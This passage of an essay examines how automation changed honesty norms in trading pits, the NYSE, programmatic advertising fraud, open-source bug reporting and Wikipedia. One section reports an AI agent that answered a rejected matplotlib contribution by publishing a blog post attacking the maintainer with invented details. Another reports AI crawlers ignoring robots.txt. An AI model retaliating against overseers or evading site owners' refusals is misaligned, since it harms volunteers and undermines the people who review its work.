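One custom from the Merc's busiest pit survived the move to electronic trading. The pit traded Eurodollar futures, which follow dollar interest rates, and prices there might not move for hours. The first trader to quote a better price had the right to be filled first, and a broker with a large order would then divide the rest "fairly" among everyone quoting the same price.

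The pit's traders began moving to Globex in 2004, after the Merc's leaders threatened to close the pit unless a quarter of Eurodollar trading went electronic. First come, first served worked badly on Globex because someone could post an order for 20,000 or 50,000 contracts and stay at the head of the queue all day, leaving nothing for anyone behind them. About a year later the Merc switched to sharing each incoming order in proportion to the size of the bids. In MacKenzie's example, if trader A bids for 40 contracts and trader B bids for 20 at the same price, and someone offers 30, A gets 20 and B gets 10. After the Merc merged with the Board of Trade in 2007, the algorithm also gave priority to the first trader to improve the price, apparently in direct imitation of the pits.

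The exchange's matching algorithm kept the pit's practice of sharing an incoming order among bidders, but without the broker's sense of what was fair. Suppose A bids for 40 contracts and B, who wants 15, bids for 20. The algorithm splits an incoming order for 30 in proportion to their bids, so B gets only 10. If B bids for 40 instead, each trader gets 15. The only risk is that a much larger order arrives and B has to buy all 40. MacKenzie reports that automated systems normally submit larger orders than their users want filled, often much larger. A pit broker who noticed a trader exaggerating could have given them less next time. The algorithm uses only the size of each bid, so exaggeration became an ordinary part of trading.

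### Thirty seconds or one

The NYSE kept its floor well after London and Paris had closed theirs. Its specialists held call auctions, gathering the brokers' orders and setting one price for all of them, which could take up to 30 seconds. Regulation NMS, a set of SEC rules from 2005 that linked the American exchanges, required them to respond to incoming orders within one second, starting in 2007. The NYSE had hoped for an exemption, but the SEC's chief economist, Lawrence Harris, argued that one would give specialists an unfair advantage. For most of the trading day, regulators had thus ruled out the slow face-to-face auction that the floor had developed around.

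The exchange first tried running an algorithm and the specialists side by side, in a system called Hybrid, but it went badly. By the time a specialist had matched an order, an algorithm had often filled it elsewhere. Specialists and brokers took part in close to 20% of trading in 2006 and little more than half that a year later. The exchange's share of the market fell from 83% in 2003 to 27% in 2009, though cheaper rivals, some owned by the big Wall Street banks, were also taking business from it.

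A second design, introduced in November 2008, kept people for the opening, the close and emergencies. Specialists became "designated market makers" who traded through their own algorithms. They gave up their early look at customers' orders in exchange for lighter duties. Beunza and Millo spent an hour beside one of them in 2009, and no broker came by to talk.

The exchange had emergency price limits called Liquidity Replenishment Points. When a stock's price passed one, automatic trading in it stopped and the market maker held an auction by hand.

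### The flash crash

At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund manager set an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Minis, futures on the S&P 500 share index that trade on Globex. The contracts covered nearly $4 billion of shares. According to the official investigation, the algorithm was set to sell faster when trading was heavier, on the assumption that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and resold them almost at once. Few firms wanted to keep what they bought, but volume soared, so the algorithm sold faster.

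American shares fell by more than 5% in the five minutes after 2:41. Many high-frequency algorithms sold their holdings and stopped trading, because they had reached their risk limits or their owners had switched them off. The only offers left for some stocks were stub quotes, token prices of one cent or $99,999.99 that no one is expected to accept. Accenture shares, which had been trading at about $40.50, sold for a cent. By 3:00 prices had almost entirely recovered.

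Exchanges without a floor afterwards cancelled about 15,000 trades made at absurd prices, while the NYSE floor cancelled none. Those numbers come from a letter to the SEC by the NYSE's own counsel, but Beunza and Millo find the same contrast in the official report. They conclude that the people on the floor did better because they could make sense of events and enforce norms.

The NYSE had slow-downs as well as people on its floor, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The exchange's switches to manual trading normally activated about 50 times a day, but on May 6 they activated more than 70,000 times. Once automatic trading in a stock has stopped, its price won't fall to a cent in a few seconds, whether or not people are present. Beunza and Millo point out that NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange with the same owner, had to cancel trades like the others, so the NYSE's name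 and management can't explain the difference. But Arca had no floor to switch to, so it doesn't help separate the effect of the people from the effect of the pause.

The people on the floor evidently used the time they had. Brokers ran to the post where Procter & Gamble traded and agreed that no news could explain the fall. The stock's lowest price was $56 at the NYSE and $39 elsewhere. The exchange's share of trading rose to 26% that half-hour, from 21% on earlier days, so the floor had not simply stood aside. Still, recognising a false price takes judgment, and nobody had to sanction anyone for it.

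The main evidence for norm enforcement is that market makers on the floor had a duty to commit their own money in a crisis, while the high-frequency firms had no such duty and stopped trading. But that duty was a written obligation to an exchange that also paid the market makers subsidies. Beunza and Millo do not describe anyone on the floor being frozen out that afternoon, or fearing it. The old norms may still have worked unseen, since a successful threat does not have to be carried out. Even so, the episode is much stronger evidence for the effect of pauses and formal duties than for that of informal norms. Separating these effects would require a comparison with an electronic exchange that had the same slow-downs but no people, on a similar day.

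### Written rules, prosecutors and cheaper trades

Automation was usually good for customers, who no longer had to pay a broker just to carry an order into a pit. Beunza and Millo cite a 2011 study by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, which found that automation narrowed the gap between the prices at which one can buy and sell a share, a basic cost of trading. Anyone who wants to restore the old norms has to weigh them against these savings.

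Written rules took over some of what the norms had done. In November 2010 the SEC approved rules that ended stub quotes by requiring market makers to keep their prices within a set distance of the market's. This duty is much lighter than a specialist's.

The best example of the change is spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Suppose a future trades at around 100. A spoofer who wants to sell a few contracts at a good price posts bids for 500 contracts at 99. Other traders take this for strong demand and raise their own bids. The spoofer sells to them and cancels the bids at 99.

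Traders at their screens could punish a spoofer without knowing who it was. Zaloom worked alongside some in London, who watched for sudden jumps in the quantities on offer, such as from 471 to 971. A trader who suspected a bluff could sell into the fake bids, and the spoofer then had to buy contracts they never wanted and perhaps could not pay for. Unlike most punishment, this could earn money for the punisher, so nobody had to make a sacrifice for the common good. But it took nerve and a lot of money, and the spoofer could start again a minute later, still anonymous. Other traders did better by trading alongside the spoofers they spotted instead of punishing them.

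The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made spoofing illegal in American futures markets. The act covers conduct "commonly known to the trade" as spoofing, which it defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel. Congress used the traders' term but made the state responsible for punishment. In Hadfield's account of Athens, by contrast, citizens carried out the courts' rulings.

Unlike the trading pits, electronic markets record every order, including cancelled ones, and prosecutors can use those records. They still have to prove intent, because honest traders cancel orders all the time. In 2015 Michael Coscia became the first person convicted under the ban, after the programmer who wrote Coscia's software told the jury that its large orders were designed to avoid being filled. If an AI agent had worked out the same trick itself, there might have been no instruction to place such orders and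 no programmer to testify about it.

The law also works slowly. Navinder Sarao, who traded from a family home in west London, was spoofing E-Minis on the day of the flash crash. American prosecutors did not charge him until 2015, and he pleaded guilty the next year. Pit traders could not send anyone to prison, but they would have stopped dealing with a known cheat by the afternoon.

### Gossip without exclusion

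It is harder to say whether the high-frequency firms hold one another to any norms. MacKenzie interviewed 54 people in the business for *Material Signals*, and many would discuss common practices, though they usually kept their own "secret sauce" to themselves. But MacKenzie mainly studied which patterns in the data their algorithms react to and how those patterns arose, which offers little evidence of what the firms think of one another's conduct. By 2016 an algorithm had to react to the simplest patterns in under a millionth of a second, so any disapproval would have to come afterwards, from people reading the records.

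Traders still talk about each other. In *Humming the Wedding March*, MacKenzie reports that every market he knows well is full of gossip about who is doing what and why, and that he has met few professional traders who think they face an impersonal market. But in Feinberg's game, gossip worked best when players could also exclude the people they had heard about, and a trader on an anonymous exchange can't do that.

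When the sums are large enough, traders find ways to identify one another. Some sign their orders on supposedly anonymous systems by bidding for, say, 10,000,467 shares, so that those who know the code will recognise the 467. Others use a telephone broker instead of the screen. The broker isn't allowed to say that Deutsche Bank is buying but can sometimes mention "a big German".

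## What happened to honesty in automated advertising markets?

Programs have always run the auctions that place ads on websites, whereas people once traded shares and futures on floors that had their own norms. The auctions move too fast for a person to follow, and one group of fraudsters requested more than 442 million bids in a single day. Advertisers want to buy people's attention, but neither they nor the sellers are present when somebody is supposed to be looking at the ad. The industry calls views and clicks that don't come from genuine human interest "invalid traffic".

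### One ad, sold in milliseconds

Suppose a shoe company wants to reach runners, and someone opens a newspaper's web page about marathons. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) of eight men for advertising fraud describes how ad space on such a page is sold. A supply-side platform, which sells ad space for publishers, auctions the blank space on the page. It receives details such as the page's address and the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Demand-side platforms, which buy for advertisers, then bid. The auction ends within milliseconds, before the page appears, and the winner's ad loads into the space. If the shoe company wins, its money passes from the demand-side platform to the supply-side platform, and often through an ad network or two, before it reaches the newspaper. Each company on the way takes a fee.

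If the visitor is a program, the newspaper is well placed to notice, because its servers record every visit. But publishers commonly earn money for each view or click, so the newspaper would lose income by reporting the program. The platforms handle requests from many sites and could spot a visitor that reads day and night, but they would lose their fees by turning it away.

The shoe company has the best reason to complain but the least information. Adalytics, which sells advertising analysis, reported in *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* (2025) that some brands can't get records of individual views. Each false view also costs too little to be worth tracing. On the day of the 442 million bid requests, the fraudsters made about $56,000 from 16 million false views, or roughly a third of a cent each.

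Intermediaries have little reason to ask questions, and the indictment includes an example. In December 2016, an employee of an ad network sent a list of publishers' sites to Sergey Ovsyannikov, who ran a fraudulent network, and asked for more traffic. The next day, one of Ovsyannikov's associates added ten of those sites to a list of sites to imitate. The ad network later paid more than $340,000 for that month's traffic. Prosecutors did not allege that the employee knew the traffic was fake.

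### False visitors, false pages and hidden ads

The simplest fraud is to send bots, programs that load pages automatically, to a site that earns money from ads. A fraudster can also imitate a reputable site by offering ad space on a nearly blank page under that site's address. The real publisher loses money and reputation, but it isn't a party to the sale and may never hear of it.

Hidden ads can deceive advertisers even when a real person is reading a real page. The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020), an American industry standard, lists transparent ads, stacked ads and ads squeezed into a single pixel. A reader sees at most the top ad in a stack, but every advertiser in it may pay for a view.

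From September 2014 to December 2016, Aleksandr Zhukov ran an ad network called Media Methane, which other networks paid to place ads on publishers' sites. Instead, in a scheme known as Methbot, Zhukov rented more than 2,000 servers in commercial data centres to pose as visitors and load the ads on blank pages with the faked web addresses of more than 6,000 publishers, including *The New York Times*.

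The servers also had to pass for people, so Zhukov's programmers copied whatever the industry's filters measured. They made these sybils, or fake visitors, scroll, move a mouse and click a random number of times. One member of the group wrote that the sybils had to watch videos for 60 to 90 seconds, because advertisers often would not pay for less. Zhukov wanted about 40% of them to appear to be logged in to Facebook. The group also leased hundreds of thousands of IP addresses and falsified the registers to make the addresses look residential.

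In December 2016 a New York cybersecurity firm exposed the scheme, and the group began deleting its emails. Police in Bulgaria arrested Zhukov in 2018, and a jury in Brooklyn convicted him in May 2021. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*, companies had paid more than $7 million for views that never happened, and Zhukov had pocketed more than $4.8 million. The judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million.

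Ovsyannikov had bought fake traffic from Zhukov's group and advised them on making it look real. Between December 2015 and October 2018, he and two associates ran a larger scheme, 3ve. They used computers infected with malware, and at one point had access to more than 1.7 million of them. The computers loaded ads in hidden browsers, on pages imitating more than 86,000 sites. The group also checked millions of IP addresses to find which ones security firms had flagged. Ovsyannikov warned the others not to use flagged computers on platforms that relied on those firms.

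The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts* puts the cost of 3ve to businesses at more than $29 million. Ovsyannikov and Yevgeniy Timchenko pleaded guilty. The third man, Aleksandr Isaev, was still at large in 2022, when Switzerland handed over $15.1 million of the proceeds.

In both cases the government reported recovering less than the fraud had brought in. A fraudster who expects to return only part of the money, and only if caught, still profits, so the deterrent has to come mainly from prison. But few fraudsters go to prison. DoubleVerify (2025), a verification company that supplied evidence against Zhukov, calls his conviction one of the only convictions of its kind.

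### Seller lists, standards and paid checks

In 2017 the IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, made imitation harder by introducing ads.txt. A publisher posts this file on its own site to name the companies that may sell its ad space. If Media Methane offers space on *The New York Times*, a buyer can open the newspaper's file and see that the company isn't listed. A second file, sellers.json, followed in 2019. Platforms use it to list the sellers they represent, so that buyers can find out who is behind an offer.

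Both files help buyers trace a seller if the buyers check them, but neither shows whether a visitor is a person. A fraudster who owns a website can post an accurate ads.txt file there and then send bots to the site.

The industry relies on the Media Rating Council, an association of media companies, advertisers and agencies, to set standards for detecting false visitors. Its 2020 standard defines general invalid traffic as traffic that routine checks can find, such as visits from known data centres and from bots that identify themselves as bots when they load a page. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes more analysis to find, and includes false site addresses, bots posing as people and traffic from infected computers. Every measurement company that the council accredits must remove general invalid traffic from the counts used to charge advertisers. The council strongly encourages, but doesn't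 require, companies to look for sophisticated invalid traffic, which is the kind that Methbot and 3ve produced.

The council thus serves as this market's classification institution, in Hadfield and Weingast's sense. MediaPost's *MRC Releases Invalid Traffic Update, Includes Property-Level Reporting* describes how measurement companies now report invalid traffic site by site, so that buyers can punish the worst sites by avoiding them. But the council doesn't examine invoices, so its accreditation can't show whether an advertiser paid for a false view.

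The standard requires companies to remove false views after the ad has loaded. It doesn't require them to block bots beforehand because, as the Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) explains, when a platform refuses to show a bot an ad, the bot's owner learns it has been detected and can adjust. The worry is realistic, since 3ve's operators kept track of which computers security firms had flagged. The council concedes that a "material amount" of sophisticated invalid traffic very likely goes undetected.

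Many advertisers pay verification firms such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science to help block bots before the auction. Three people who work for ad buyers told the trade publication behind AdExchanger's *Adalytics* that the firms charge a share of the ad price for this filtering, whether or not bots get through.

### Bots that announced themselves

Adalytics tested these filters in its March 2025 report. It used the records of three automated crawlers, so it knew that every ad in the data had gone to a bot. The first, HTTP Archive, loads millions of pages a month to study how people build websites. It identifies itself as a bot on each visit and has been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013. The second, URLScan.io, examines suspicious sites and often presents itself as an ordinary browser. A company that asked for anonymity supplied the third set of records. Adalytics then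 searched the ads' code for signs of who had bought, sold and checked them.

The crawlers had received ads from thousands of brands over at least five years. Some US Navy ads went to declared bots even though the ads' code contained a label referring to DoubleVerify's bot avoidance. An IAS tool for publishers classed declared bots as valid human visitors 17% of the time, and undeclared ones 77% of the time. Bots sometimes received ads even when they were detected. In February 2023, the IAS tool marked the URLScan crawler's visit to a quilting blog as invalid, but the crawler still received an ad for the Grand Ole Opry. PPC Land's *Bot traffic costing advertisers billions as fraud detection fails, investigation reveals* quotes Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who reviewed the findings, comparing the detection of declared bots to recognising a sock puppet that holds up a sign saying what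 it is.

DoubleVerify replied that advertisers do not pay for such views, because it later removes them from the billable count. It found that more than 90% of the report's examples came from URLScan, which doesn't identify itself as a bot, and that 62 of the 115 examples showed no trace of DoubleVerify's measurement. It also said it had detected every impression for which it still had full data.

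The Media Rating Council largely took the verification firms' side. It pointed out that DoubleVerify and another firm, HUMAN Security, only advise on which visitors are bots, while the platforms decide whether to show an ad. It added that companies sometimes deliberately let an ad go to a known bot to avoid revealing that they have detected it, and thought this might explain most of what Adalytics saw. But the council had not tested the individual examples, and its audits did not cover IAS's publisher tool.

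The dispute is therefore about whether advertisers paid for ads shown to declared bots. Adalytics wrote that some advertisers' records and invoices suggested they had. In court, however, it argued that its report never implied DoubleVerify's customers were billed for specific ads, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Battles Adalytics Over 'Bot' Report*. DoubleVerify's assurance is based on its own records. The crawler data is good evidence that ads reached easily recognised bots, but it can't show how much money advertisers lost or how often filters miss bots designed to commit fraud.

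DoubleVerify sued Adalytics for defamation and false advertising. In April 2026, a federal court in Maryland let most of the case go ahead without deciding whose account is right (Tushnet, 2026, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*). The judge found some of DoubleVerify's allegations sufficient but not "overly compelling". MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit* reports that Adalytics calls the suit an effort to shut down criticism.

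In the gossip experiments by Feinberg's and Wu's teams, players could warn others about a cheat for free, but a company that publishes a warning in the advertising market can face years in court. DoubleVerify also has a fair point that loose accusations are dangerous. It alleges that its share price fell and that worried customers called, which it did not deserve if Adalytics's report was misleading. Adalytics competes with DoubleVerify, which gives people another reason to hesitate before acting on the report.

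### Why estimates of fraud differ so much

Court records give the most reliable figures for ad fraud, but those figures are also the smallest and cover only detected schemes. Two of these schemes, Methbot and 3ve, together cost businesses at least $36 million.

Forecasts are thousands of times larger. Adalytics cites one from the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade group, that ad fraud would probably exceed $50 billion by 2025. It also cites Juniper Research, a market research company, which put losses in 2019 at $51 million a day (about $19 billion a year) and expected them to reach $100 billion a year by 2023, more than five times as much.

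Advertisers can use a high estimate of bot traffic to press for refunds. Verification firms can use it to sell protection, but they also benefit from a low estimate of how much gets past their filters. DoubleVerify says that declared bots and known data centres account for well under 1% of automated ad views, and that its filter cuts the share from declared bots to below 0.03%. It also describes sophisticated fraud as a problem worth billions. The Arena Group, a publisher, told Adalytics that bots make up 25% to 30% of visits to its sites. This is compatible with DoubleVerify's figure because Arena counts visits rather than ad views and tries not to show ads to bots.

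A more direct method is to send known bots and count how many the filters catch. Adalytics recounts that the fraud researcher Shailin Dhar bought bot visits to a website he had set up and found that IAS recognised only 17% of them. This is a useful warning, but it comes from a single site and dates from 2017.

A 2023 study by the ANA, the American advertisers' association, tracked ad spending by 21 companies that spent $123 million between them. Of each dollar that entered a demand-side platform, 36 cents effectively reached consumers. Fees took 29 cents, and 35 cents went on poor-quality views, including ads that nobody could see. By the third quarter of 2025, the share reaching consumers had risen to 47.1%, or 39.0% including internet-connected television (ANA, 2025).

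Advertisers vary widely around this average. In the ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) for the first quarter, the figure was 54.0% for the better-performing half and 32.1% for the rest. The weaker half lost more than twice as much to ads that nobody could see or measure. Careful buyers can evidently reduce these losses. Fiducia, the association's partner, reports that Kimberly-Clark got 45.7% more good-quality views per dollar after it began to examine its purchases view by view. These studies count bots as losses but don't measure dishonesty, since an ad at the bottom of a page can go unseen without anybody cheating.

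### A bot with a real customer

The industry's rules treat nonhuman visitors as worthless to advertisers. Suppose a runner asks an AI agent to find a pair of shoes, and the agent opens a review with a shoe company's ad beside it. No person sees the ad, but nobody has cheated, and a real purchase may follow. Either the shoe company pays for an ad that nobody saw, or the publisher earns nothing for a review that may have led to the sale.

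For now, verification firms sort agents mainly by whether they declare themselves. HUMAN Security classifies declared agents from every major provider as general invalid traffic, and undeclared or deceptive automation as sophisticated invalid traffic. IAS told Digiday that it reports declared agents as general invalid traffic rather than fraud, so that advertisers do not pay for that traffic. The sums are probably still small, because agent traffic grew very fast in 2025 but remained a tiny percentage of the total, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), which summarises HUMAN's data.

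Under this scheme, a shopping agent that uses a site's ordinary pages without identifying itself falls into the same category as Methbot, even though it works for a real customer. But an agent that identifies itself may be blocked. Adalytics found that the Reuters and *Wall Street Journal* sites block visitors that declare themselves to be bots. The rules give developers a reason not to disclose what their agents are, and some operators of harmless bots already choose not to. When a DoubleVerify representative asked URLScan's chief executive whether the scanner should announce itself, he answered that this "would defeat the purpose of the tool".

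The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement*, published in July 2026, lists "human-involved" agent traffic among several grey areas. The council expects to complete new standards in phases through early 2027. The IAB Tech Lab has issued guidance to help publishers tell useful automation from invalid traffic instead of blocking every bot (TV Technology, *IAB Tech Lab Releases Guidance for Managing AI Crawlers and Bots*). AdExchanger's commentary *Advertising’s Next Audience Isn’t Human, So We Must Rethink the Value* argues that the term "invalid traffic" no longer fits agents acting for real people.

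Exempting such agents without checking them would help fraudsters, because an operation like Methbot could present each of its bots as somebody's shopping assistant. Someone would have to confirm that each agent has a principal, and the natural place to check would be a register of agents, which Hadfield and Koh note does not yet exist.

### Did this market ever have a norm of honesty?

People in advertising plainly hold the normative one of Bicchieri's two expectations, that others think people ought to be honest. The Arena Group told Adalytics that serving ads to bots betrays advertisers' trust. Even Mikhail Andreev, one of Methbot's programmers, acknowledged to associates that "companies that get fooled consider it fraud".

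The empirical expectation, that others really are honest, seems to be much weaker. Dhar thinks fraud is built into the foundation of the trade. A publisher who believes that has little reason to give up income from bots while rivals take it, although Arena maintains that refusing bots costs nothing in the long run.

No comparable count of false views exists from before the auctions, so nobody can measure how much honesty declined. The industry founded the Media Rating Council in 1963 to check audience measurements, so advertisers did not simply trust media companies in earlier decades either. The evidence suggests that the automated market more likely developed without an effective norm of honesty than lost one. Automation probably did remove the acquaintance between buyer and seller. A company that buys space directly from a newspaper knows who has its money and can stop buying, but in an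 open auction it may not know who has its money or whom to stop buying from.

Buyers have been moving back toward sellers they know. By mid-2025, private marketplaces, in which publishers invite selected buyers, accounted for nearly 88% of automated ad spending, according to the ANA (2025). Private deals don't guarantee a human audience, because Adalytics found that its crawlers were shown ads from them. Relying on known sellers also brings back a problem from the Chicago trading pits, where honest newcomers without contacts had trouble finding anyone to trade with.

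## What happens to volunteer communities when AI agents join in?

Much of what people use online depends on unpaid reviewers, whereas traders and advertisers make money from the markets they police. Strangers propose changes to Wikipedia articles or to open-source software, whose code anyone may read and improve, and experienced members decide which changes to keep. These members reply curtly to people who waste their time, and may eventually ban them.

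The effort needed to contribute also protected these communities, without anyone having to enforce a rule. Writing a plausible contribution took hours and some skill, so few people bothered unless they had something to offer. With AI it takes minutes, but a person still has to spend time judging the result.

### Ninety minutes of review

The curl project maintains a free program for transferring data over the internet, which runs in phones, cars and televisions. A team of seven handles reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupies three or four members for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. If the sender spent five minutes with a chatbot, the team spends at least 18 times as long on the report.

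By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's security reports to curl had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities, meaning flaws an attacker could exploit. At that rate, the team spends 30 to 240 hours for each real vulnerability it finds. Some members may have only three hours a week for curl.

The project also ran a bug bounty, which awarded over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities between 2019 and January 2026, or roughly $1,150 each. A report with a 1% chance of being right was therefore worth about $11.50 to its sender. Few people would spend an afternoon on a report for that amount, but more would spend five minutes.

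Sanctions did little to change this. HackerOne, the platform that received the reports, lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report, but a newcomer can open another account the next week, so the penalty is a weak deterrent. Curl also banned and publicly ridiculed people who sent AI-written junk.

In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would stop paying for reports at the end of January. He suspected that the payments had caused much of the flood of reports. But other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had seen flat or slightly declining numbers of reports, so money can't be the only cause.

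### When the reports got better

Reports fell substantially after the bounty ended, then picked up again and were much better, even though reporters were no longer paid. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before the junk reports began. Many more of the rest identified ordinary bugs. Dropping the bounty may have discouraged careless reporters, but better AI models probably mattered more, because people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

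Curl has gained from AI. Stenberg wrote in May 2026 that AI code scanners had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and that probably a dozen or more of the findings were vulnerabilities. A commenter from another project, HAProxy, welcomed the chance to fix bugs more than ten years old before an attacker could use them.

The gains came with more work. In his weekly email of October 24, 2026, Stenberg described a stretch with about ten new reports a day. If each report took the lowest of his 2025 time estimates, that would mean 15 hours of work a day. That estimate may now be too low, since Stenberg notes in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that higher-quality reports take longer to assess.

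Curl had enrolled in a free scanning service run by Anthropic, and the first email, sent in November, listed 45 vulnerabilities. As Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the team agreed that five were vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The last finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it reported. So 41 of the 45 findings were useful, but people were needed to catch the one with the dangerous fix.

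Nobody in this phase was cheating, so the usual sanctions don't apply. Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore AI-written reports because, as *ignore the slop* (2026) points out, that would leave users with real holes in their software. He still expects people to explain a problem briefly in their own words. He calls pasting a long machine-written explanation rude, and curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now asks reporters not to do it.

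The project has otherwise tried to reduce or spread the load. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. Since October 26 it has handled all but the most serious reports in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. Companies that build curl into their products could pay for more reviewers, but he expects little from them. Most seem content to rely on security that a few people maintain, which resembles the second-order free-riding described earlier.

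### An agent attacks a maintainer

Curl's reviewers lost time, and in February 2026 a volunteer at another project also had his reputation attacked. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project required a person who understood the code to take responsibility for each change. An AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to make the software slightly faster, and Shambaugh closed the request.

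The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) says the agent used his past contributions to make him look like a hypocrite and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent advised others to "fight back" against gatekeeping.

The agent used gossip and public shaming, the ordinary tools of norm enforcement, against the person enforcing the rule. It worked to some extent. In a follow-up of the same title, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. His estimate is only an impression of a self-selected group, but readers of the agent's post would have had to dig through the original discussion to learn why he had closed the request.

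He had reserved the task for beginners. Writing it up took him longer than making the change would have, but he wanted to give a new programmer some practice and a way into the project. An agent has no use for either. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have turned down the same code from a person.

Shambaugh had much more to lose than the agent's operator. He works under his own name, and a future employer may search for it. The operator could drop the agent's name without consequence, and nobody knew who was behind it. The operator eventually came forward, still anonymously, and called it a social experiment, according to a copy of Shambaugh's account on Longterm Wiki. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

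Shambaugh could not tell at first whether the agent had acted on its own or on somebody's instructions. He thinks the difference matters little, since one person with a hundred agents could do this to thousands of people. But it does matter for enforcing norms. If an operator ordered the attack, people who can find the operator can blame them like any other harasser. If nobody ordered it, observers first have to agree on whether leaving an agent unsupervised is itself a breach.

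The gossip went wrong again when the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. The site later admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh guesses that a chatbot could not open his site, which blocks AI scrapers, and made up plausible quotations instead.

Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now bars agents from interacting directly with the project, including by submitting code or commenting. People may still use AI to understand the code or get ideas, but the project closes AI-written submissions for beginners' tasks. These rules protect human connection as well as reviewing time. When fifteen maintainers met at the EuroPython conference in 2026 to discuss AI, they kept returning to the loss of that connection, Wasser reports in *When the Human Disappears* (2026). A reviewer who patiently corrects a beginner may gain a colleague, and that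 prospect is part of what makes the effort worthwhile.

### Deleting as fast as machines write

Wikipedia's editors normally discuss an article for seven days before deleting it, and a machine can write a great many articles in that time. In August 2025, editors of the English edition agreed to let administrators delete some AI-generated articles immediately. According to Slashdot's summary of the new policy, the two main grounds are phrases addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and fabricated citations, such as a reference to beetle research in a computer science article.

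Both grounds are evidence that nobody read the text before submitting it, and an administrator can often confirm them quickly. The rule reduces the work of judging submissions and gives hundreds of administrators the same definition of a breach. Editors also keep a list of stylistic signs of AI writing, but *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* reports that these signs alone don't justify a quick deletion. That protects people who happen to write like a chatbot, but it also lets anyone avoid the rule by deleting the telltale phrase and checking the references, much as Methbot's programmers avoided the advertising filters.

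Wikipedia's community has since gone further. Its page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content describes AI writing and rewriting of articles as largely prohibited. Once editors determine that a user has a history of using AI this way, anyone may undo that user's changes without reviewing them one by one. Whoever wants the text back must check it, for example by confirming that the sources support it. This saves reviewers work, but some good edits are lost.

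Wikipedia has also long used machines to enforce its norms. Since 2010, a program called ClueBot NG has undone obvious vandalism, such as insults pasted into an article, often within seconds. It went down four times in early 2011, and Geiger and Halfaker used the gaps as a natural experiment in *When the Levee Breaks* (2013). Without the bot, bad edits stayed up for almost twice as long, but people eventually removed them. The bot saved volunteers work under a norm they already agreed on and could enforce without it. It handled clear cases, which are much easier than a fluent article containing a false claim.

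### A request to stay away

Shambaugh's site blocks AI scrapers. For most of the web's history, site owners relied on requests instead. In 1994 the programmer Martijn Koster proposed that each site post a file, robots.txt, listing the pages that crawlers (programs that automatically collect web pages) should not visit. A crawler is supposed to read the file first, but nothing stops it from ignoring the list.

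Search engines mostly complied. They were few and easy to identify, and they needed site owners' goodwill, so a breach put a lot of business at risk. They also had little to gain from one, because sites wanted the visitors that search engines sent and so asked them to skip only a few pages.

AI companies collect pages to train models or to answer questions directly, and a person who has the answer may never visit the site, so site owners began to refuse their crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within a single year, owners had closed off more than a quarter of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection of training text. More pages are now off limits, so a crawler gains much more by ignoring robots.txt than it used to.

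Measurements from 2025 suggest that compliance with robots.txt was slipping, though unevenly. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms, reported that the share of AI bot visits that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to 12.9% by the end of March 2025. TollBit benefits from concern about this, but Kim and colleagues had no such product to sell. They changed the robots.txt files on their own institution's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. *Scrapers Selectively Respect Robots.txt Directives* (2025) reports their findings that bots complied less as the instructions became stricter, and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all.

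Some of this reflects a real disagreement between site owners and AI companies about which visits the old norm covers. In August 2025 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser to reach sites that had refused it. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misidentified some of the traffic, and that an assistant fetching a page for a user isn't a crawler.

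Website owners have meanwhile turned to blocking crawlers, charging them for access and suing AI companies. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that charges crawlers for each page. In June 2025 Reddit, whose forums depend on volunteer moderators, sued Anthropic, alleging that its bots kept visiting after the company said it had blocked them from the site. Anthropic disputed the claims. Blocks can also stop crawlers that have always respected websites' requests, such as those run by archives and researchers, and small projects are less able than AI companies to pay for access.

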